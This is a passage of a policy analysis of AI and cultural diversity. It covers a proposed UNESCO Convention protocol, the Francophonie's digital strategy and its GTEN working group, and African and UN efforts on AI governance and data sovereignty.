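Suppose Togo asks a streaming service to report how often it recommends Togolese songs. Togo is a small market, so the company might ignore the request or leave. If 40 countries required the same report in the same format, the company could build it once, and refusing would put its business in all 40 at risk. Shared requirements work better for transparency than for quotas, because each country would want different works shown. CDCE's *10th Session of the Conference of Parties to the Convention* (2025) makes transparency a central part of the case for binding rules, and asks that states be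 able to demand it at every stage of an AI system's life cycle.

A protocol would not bind the United States, which has stayed outside the Convention. That matters little in law, because American platforms must follow local rules anyway, but Washington can retaliate against the countries that set them. In a February 2025 memorandum against foreign rules on American technology companies, the US government threatened tariffs and objected to countries making streaming services fund local productions. The IFCCD sees this as a reason to act together. That makes sense if many states join, because punishing 40 countries is harder than punishing one. But the same threat could keep states from joining, especially smaller ones, which have the most to fear from retaliation.

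Existing trade agreements could also limit a protocol's effect. Under Article 20, the Convention does not change its parties' obligations under other treaties, and a protocol with the same clause wouldn't either. A state that has promised another country free trade in digital products would still be bound by that promise after ratifying the protocol. The North American trade agreement of 2020 exempts Canada's cultural industries, but lets the United States respond with measures of equivalent commercial effect. A protocol might be more useful before a government signs such a deal, as a reason to refuse such terms.

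A protocol would also take time. The 2005 Convention came into force 17 months after its adoption. At that pace, a protocol adopted in mid-2029 would take effect in late 2030, and national laws would come later. FICDC cites Alexandra Xanthaki, the UN special rapporteur on cultural rights, in support of its case. She found in July 2025 that existing international law could not solve the problems AI creates for culture. But a protocol would be a long and complex reform, and the brief also quotes her warning that there is no time to plan such reforms.

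Supporters of a protocol accept that it will be slow. In its *Recommendations of the Reflection Group on the diversity of cultural expressions* (2025), the CDCE calls the protocol a mid-term objective that should not overshadow immediate action on the other recommendations. In June 2025 both coalitions also wanted a general declaration in the meantime. Supporters point out that the Convention once looked politically difficult too. Morin-Desailly recalls that it succeeded despite American resistance because the EU stayed united and China, Brazil, India and the African group supported it. A protocol that kept to general duties, such as reporting and testing, would stay useful longer than one written around the recommendation systems of the 2020s.

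The three roadmaps are the best evidence that better guidelines wouldn't be enough, but they don't show that a treaty would do better. Governments may have ignored the guidelines because they were optional, in which case binding rules would help. They may also have lacked the staff, money or interest, in which case many would not ratify a protocol, or would ratify it and do little. The second explanation seems more likely for poorer countries. The IFCCD itself warned that a protocol could produce regional disparities unless UNESCO quickly carried out the other recommendations, including those on capacity building.

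The content of a protocol might also divide its supporters. The coalitions have come to focus on generative AI and copyright. FICDC cites a forecast by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, that AI will put 24% of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028. CISAC has a financial interest in the issue because its members collect royalties, but the risk still seems real. The ban on copyright exceptions that Desrochers asked for would make AI developers buy licences for their training data. A large company working in French could probably afford them. A small team building a speech model for Fon would have the same legal duty, much less money, and perhaps nobody to buy a licence from. A protocol meant to help low-resource languages would need to address this problem, for example through public datasets whose contributing speakers and authors are paid.

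At the Conference in June 2025, Kodjo Cyriaque Noussouglo, president of the Togolese Coalition for Cultural Diversity, strongly backed a protocol on behalf of his own coalition and others in Africa. He also asked for preferential treatment in any digital measure, whether a protocol, a declaration or guidelines (Noussouglo, 2025, *10th Session of the Conference of Parties to the Convention*). He cited UNESCO's figure that African creative content makes up less than 3% of the cultural works available online.

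Preferential treatment comes from Article 16 of the Convention, which requires developed countries to make cultural exchange easier for artists, goods and services from developing countries, without asking for the same in return. Under a protocol, a rule on national content could help a singer from Lomé reach listeners in her own city, where the paying audience is probably small, while preferential treatment could mean that France also got platforms to show her work to listeners in Paris. This would partly address developing countries' old suspicion that digital rules would mainly serve rich countries, but it would require more from the rich countries leading the campaign. Morin-Desailly explains Article 16 at length in her introduction, but it does not appear in any of her five headings for the protocol.

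## The Francophonie's digital strategy and the voice of African states

Noussouglo spoke at UNESCO in June 2025, but Morin-Desailly's outline of a protocol does not include his request for preferential treatment. People who want African states better represented in AI rule-making may mean presence at the negotiations, the capacity to negotiate, or influence on the resulting text, and a state can have one of these without the others.

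At the Francophonie's session at the IGF that same month, a speaker from Senghor University, a francophone institution in Alexandria, hoped to join the next meeting in Geneva "if I have my visa to come", according to the Digital Watch transcript. The coordinator of Chad's national IGF said that francophones were present at such events but not active, and that sessions held in English were hard to follow. Delegates who have visas and interpreters still need to know which clauses to oppose and what to offer in return. Influence is harder to show, because it requires tracing a change in a text to the people who asked for it. The superficial references to cultural diversity that Desrochers credited to the OIF are a modest example of such influence.

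### The 2022–2026 strategy and GTEN

OIF ministers adopted a digital strategy for 2022–2026 in December 2021. It has five themes:

- narrowing the digital divide
- building skills, especially among women and young people
- strengthening francophone voices in digital governance, partly by linking countries' work on regulation
- making francophone content more discoverable
- promoting responsible and inclusive innovation

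AI has no theme of its own, which is unsurprising, as the ministers met nearly a year before the release of ChatGPT.

After a summit in Djerba, Tunisia, in November 2022, the OIF set up GTEN to turn the strategy into practical proposals. The OIF's *Rapport à la Secrétaire générale de la Francophonie* (2023) sets out the results. Martin Dahinden, a former ambassador, chaired the group for Switzerland. Switzerland also chose the rapporteur and main drafter, ICT4Peace, a Geneva foundation where Dahinden was vice-president. The other eight members came from Benin, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, France, Morocco, Romania, Vietnam, Québec and Belgium's Wallonia-Brussels Federation. Most of them worked for governments, and Tchéhouali was the only one with the title of professor. That year, 29 of the OIF's 54 full members were African states, but only three of the nine people in the group represented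 one.

GTEN met seven times in the summer of 2023. Five of the meetings were online, one for each theme, and the other two were in Geneva in July and Paris at the end of August. The group made four recommendations:

- The OIF should create a resource centre to map digital governance bodies and initiatives, and to support ministers and ambassadors. Two or three existing OIF staff would run it under a rotating committee of experts.
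- It should organise its advocacy better, with "champion" states that would each lead on a particular subject.
- It should train 1,000 specialists in digital governance within five years, including diplomats and senior officials, partly by training people who would then train others.
- It should promote discoverability by explaining AI to the public and decision-makers, working with companies, and holding an annual week of the digital Francophonie with an innovation competition.

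The first three would mostly build capacity to negotiate, which seems the right priority. An official in a small ministry could ask the centre which of forty agenda items affected her country and what its allies thought. Champions would also suit an organisation that works by consensus, because a country such as Senegal could lead on low-resource languages without waiting for everyone else. But two or three staff is very few for 88 states and governments, and even 1,000 specialists would be only about eleven for each. The recommendations also come with no budget.

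The group's recommendation on discoverability was more cautious than its discussions. According to the report, regulating algorithms and making them more transparent came up as essential, yet the group recommended that the OIF work with the private sector and make suggestions to platforms. That is much milder than Tchéhouali's demands at the IGF two years later. He may have argued for more and lost, or he may have been content with the recommendation at the time. The report doesn't attribute individual points to the nine members or the fourteen outside contributors. The clearest trace of him is a reference to the study he wrote with Agbobli for the OIF.

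### What the OIF carried out

Training has advanced the most, although not all of the progress is due to GTEN. The speaker from Senghor University told the IGF that his institution had run a course on internet governance for French-speaking diplomats and members of parliament through D-Clic, the OIF's digital training programme. He didn't say how many people had graduated, so it is hard to say how close the OIF is to 1,000. The university's separate class for diplomats dates from 2021, before GTEN existed. Boukar Michel, Chad's telecommunications minister, complained that D-Clic hadn't reached his country at all.

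In June 2026 the OIF signed an agreement with the African Development Bank on digital skills, jobs and entrepreneurship for women and young people in five African countries. Noël Ndong, who reported on the agreement in allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), saw both an ambition for sovereignty and structural limits. The programme could help many people earn a living, but training in skills such as web development does not help foreign ministries negotiate.

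By September 2026 the OIF had also held its first Forum on Digital Governance, in Geneva. The forum and the OIF's June event on AI and discoverability do part of what GTEN intended the annual week to do. The resource centre, GTEN's first recommendation, does not seem to have opened in the form the group described.

The strategy had weeks left to run when leaders met in Phnom Penh on 15 and 16 November 2026. Delegations came from 81 member states and governments, according to Xinhua's *Francophonie Summit wraps up in Cambodia, adopts 3 key outcome documents* (2026). None of the summit's three outcome documents is a new digital strategy, and the OIF does not seem to have announced one. Ministers could still adopt one without a summit, as they did in 2021.

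All three texts mention AI, but none creates a duty for platforms or developers. In OIF's *Déclaration de Phnom Penh* (2026), the leaders demanded that humans remain at the centre of AI and stressed fair pay for creators under copyright law. They also called it strategic to produce and improve data from the French-speaking world so that AI systems represent its diversity, a position close to Tchéhouali's. OIF's *Appel de Phnom Penh* (2026) cites both UNESCO's AI Recommendation and fears of cultural and linguistic uniformity. On AI, it requests only training, exchanges of expertise and cooperation on heritage, and does not mention a protocol on digital culture. OIF's *Résolution sur les situations de crise, de sortie de crise* (2026) treats malicious uses of AI as a threat to peace.

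The most practical commitment concerns an AI summit in Geneva in 2027, by which time the leaders want a stronger francophone voice in digital governance, according to OIF's *Clôture du 20e Sommet de la Francophonie à Phnom Penh*. Switzerland, a full OIF member that has already chaired GTEN, would be an obvious champion. But the members couldn't agree on a new secretary-general, or even on whether to hold a vote. They extended Louise Mushikiwabo's mandate by twelve months, so the OIF will do at least part of its preparation under a leader who is due to leave.

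### Data, Google and the missing ministers

In his second statement at the IGF, Tchéhouali said that control of data was changing the balance of power between states and technology companies, and linked it to cultural as well as digital sovereignty. He stressed that, besides data, AI models and recommender systems need labels and metadata, the descriptions attached to each item. A radio station in Dakar might own thousands of hours of Wolof recordings, for instance, but without transcripts or even a language label they would be of little use for training speech recognition. He concluded that states must not respond in isolation and that rules for the AI giants need to be much more multilateral. He did not say which forum should write those rules or what they should contain.

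Mactar Seck, of the UN Economic Commission for Africa, had just made the case for acting together more bluntly. He said that Facebook, Amazon and Google have the data, and that no single country can negotiate with Google. That is not literally true, since Google agreed with Canada in 2023 to pay news publishers about C$100 million a year under a Canadian law. But Meta responded to the same law by blocking news on its platforms, and Chad has very little leverage over a company that can do that to Canada.

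Henri Verdier, the French digital ambassador, seems to have made a similar point about Europe, though the transcript garbles the passage. It took European laws to impose rules on the platforms, because the platforms could afford to boycott France, Spain or Germany alone. This is good evidence for acting as a group, but weaker evidence for acting through the OIF, which, unlike the EU, can't pass laws that companies must obey in all its member states.

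Several speakers thought that African governments also had work to do on their own data. Seck said that three institutions in the same country will give three different figures for its population or GDP. A member of the Congolese national assembly objected that Africa has plenty of data but too little of it is digitised. Verdier reported Sam George, Ghana's digital minister, as saying that nobody will build AI products for Africans if African data stays hidden, but that foreign companies may capture the data if governments open it up. George wanted a continent-wide public infrastructure that developers could query under common rules but not privatise.

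George's idea makes Tchéhouali's "multilateral scale" more concrete, and it probably suits public records and cultural archives better than personal data. It would be hard to enforce, though, because a developer that had already trained a model on the recordings would keep most of the benefit after losing access to them. The rules would therefore have to cover what happens to the model as well as who may download the files.

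Michel blamed francophone governments themselves. He asked Verdier whether France's digital minister was always busy, and said that francophone ministers were always absent when big decisions were made, for example on the Global Digital Compact. Verdier did not respond to this in his closing remarks. Michel offered no attendance figures, and officials do much of the negotiating, so a minister's absence doesn't prove that a country had no say. But a minister can make a concession on the spot that an adviser would have to refer home. Their absence also makes it awkward for these governments to ask for more seats.

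### African and UN initiatives

The African Union, which has 55 member states, published its *Stratégie Continentale sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* in July 2024. The strategy presents AI as a way to advance Agenda 2063, the Union's long-term development plan. It is not binding, but it covers English-speaking powers such as Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa as well as the French-speaking states.

Six French-speaking African countries have since adopted common guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible AI. Niyel, an advocacy organisation, brought the countries together with support from AI4D, a programme for AI research in developing countries. According to AI4D's *Six French-speaking African countries adopt a common framework*, the guidelines are meant to give francophone Africa a structured voice in African and global debates and to serve as a basis for national strategies and laws.

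The guidelines have already gone further than most such documents, reaching a study group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, in August 2026. ITU's *Guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible artificial intelligence in French-speaking Africa* (2026) appeared in French on 28 August and in English on 15 September, with Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish versions following by the end of September. They were presumably written in French and translated by the ITU, which spared the drafters the disadvantage of working in English. ITU's *From research to governance* (2026) records that Senegal separately submitted the research behind the work with Niyel for a meeting in October. These submissions go beyond attending meetings, and they will amount to influence if the study group's own conclusions take up something from the two documents.

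The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that AI was too important for a few actors to shape, and participants called for a move from abstract ethics to practical application (Xinhua's *Une conférence internationale appelle à un système mondial de gouvernance de l'IA* (2026)). The Dialogue gives every state a place to speak, but it doesn't make law. The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. African and francophone members can make its reports better informed about their regions, but they don't negotiate for their governments, so their number is a poor measure of those governments' influence.

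Small ministries have little time for all these forums. Whitehead (2026), in *La Francophonie Convenes First Digital Governance Forum*, describes francophone Africa as building a fourth AI rulebook, with the OIF adding a layer based on language. A Lawyers Hub report supported by AFD, the French development agency, found that national AI strategies were becoming more common and that implementation was now the main challenge. If so, having a few people whose job is to apply the existing principles will help more than adding another set.

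Tchéhouali does not seem to have commented publicly on the African Union's strategy, the six-country guidelines or the two UN bodies. His work with GTEN shows that he thinks the OIF is useful, but not that he prefers it to the others.

### Whether the Francophonie is the right vehicle

Seck described the French-speaking world as a market of more than a billion people with 15 or 16% of world GDP, which overstates its strength. Cambodge Mag's *French at 348 Million Speakers* puts the number of French speakers at 348 million in 2025, so Seck's total must include hundreds of millions of people who live in OIF countries but don't speak French. The GDP figure probably includes observer states such as South Korea and Mexico, which have little reason to confront Google on behalf of French. Much of the remaining wealth is in France, Belgium and other EU countries, which already bargain through Brussels.

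A shared language is still useful because officials from Benin, Morocco and Belgium can draft a position together without interpreters, take the same courses and read each other's laws. This helps most with building capacity, the subject of GTEN's best proposals. It helps the OIF less in bargaining with companies, which depends on how many customers a company stands to lose.

The members are also very unequal. ICDS (2025), a security think tank in Estonia, criticises President Macron for championing Mushikiwabo in 2018 without consulting France's main partners, and calls his attitude paternalistic. Christophe Premat, who studies francophone culture at Stockholm University, writes in a December article, allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), that the OIF must rethink the relationship between its traditional funders and the African societies on which the future of French largely depends. He adds that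 a growing number of speakers does not bring influence unless it becomes a capacity to create, distribute, train and decide.

French came to most of these countries through colonial rule. CIRGOM, at Université Laval in Québec, recalls that Léopold Sédar Senghor, Senegal's first president, answered this objection by calling French a "marvellous tool" found in the rubble of colonialism. Verdier told the IGF that Senghor and three other leaders from former French colonies and protectorates had made France accept that it did not own the language. Lakrafi and Taché, two French members of parliament, likewise describe French as increasingly an African language, but add that its growth depends on progress in schooling. That history makes a francophone alliance legitimate for the states that want one, but Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced in March 2025 that they were leaving the OIF.

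It also doesn't settle whose interests come first when French and African languages compete for the same money. Premat notes that fluent French is not enough for an AI system to handle African references and usages. A government that cares most about Wolof or Fon may find better allies in Nigeria or Kenya, which have low-resource languages of their own, than in Belgium.

The African Union therefore looks like the better forum for building a shared data infrastructure and bargaining over African markets. The OIF is better placed to pursue the discoverability of French-language works and to train officials who work in French. Most of the OIF's African members also belong to the African Union and can work through both, provided someone keeps their positions consistent.

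Governments can also act without either organisation. Côte d'Ivoire made its own agreement in 2026 with Mistral, a French AI developer. Its culture minister also spoke up for francophone cultural sovereignty at the OIF's June event, according to IFACCA. Such a deal can bring a ministry models and engineers much sooner than a treaty could, and a smaller company may offer a single country better terms than Google would. It could also replace dependence on an American supplier with dependence on one from the former colonial power. Whether it does depends on terms such as who keeps any recordings of Baoulé or Dioula, and whether the government can take them to another developer. If twenty African governments sign separate deals with the same company, the company will know all twenty contracts while each government may know only its own, a gap GTEN's resource centre could have helped close by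 keeping copies.
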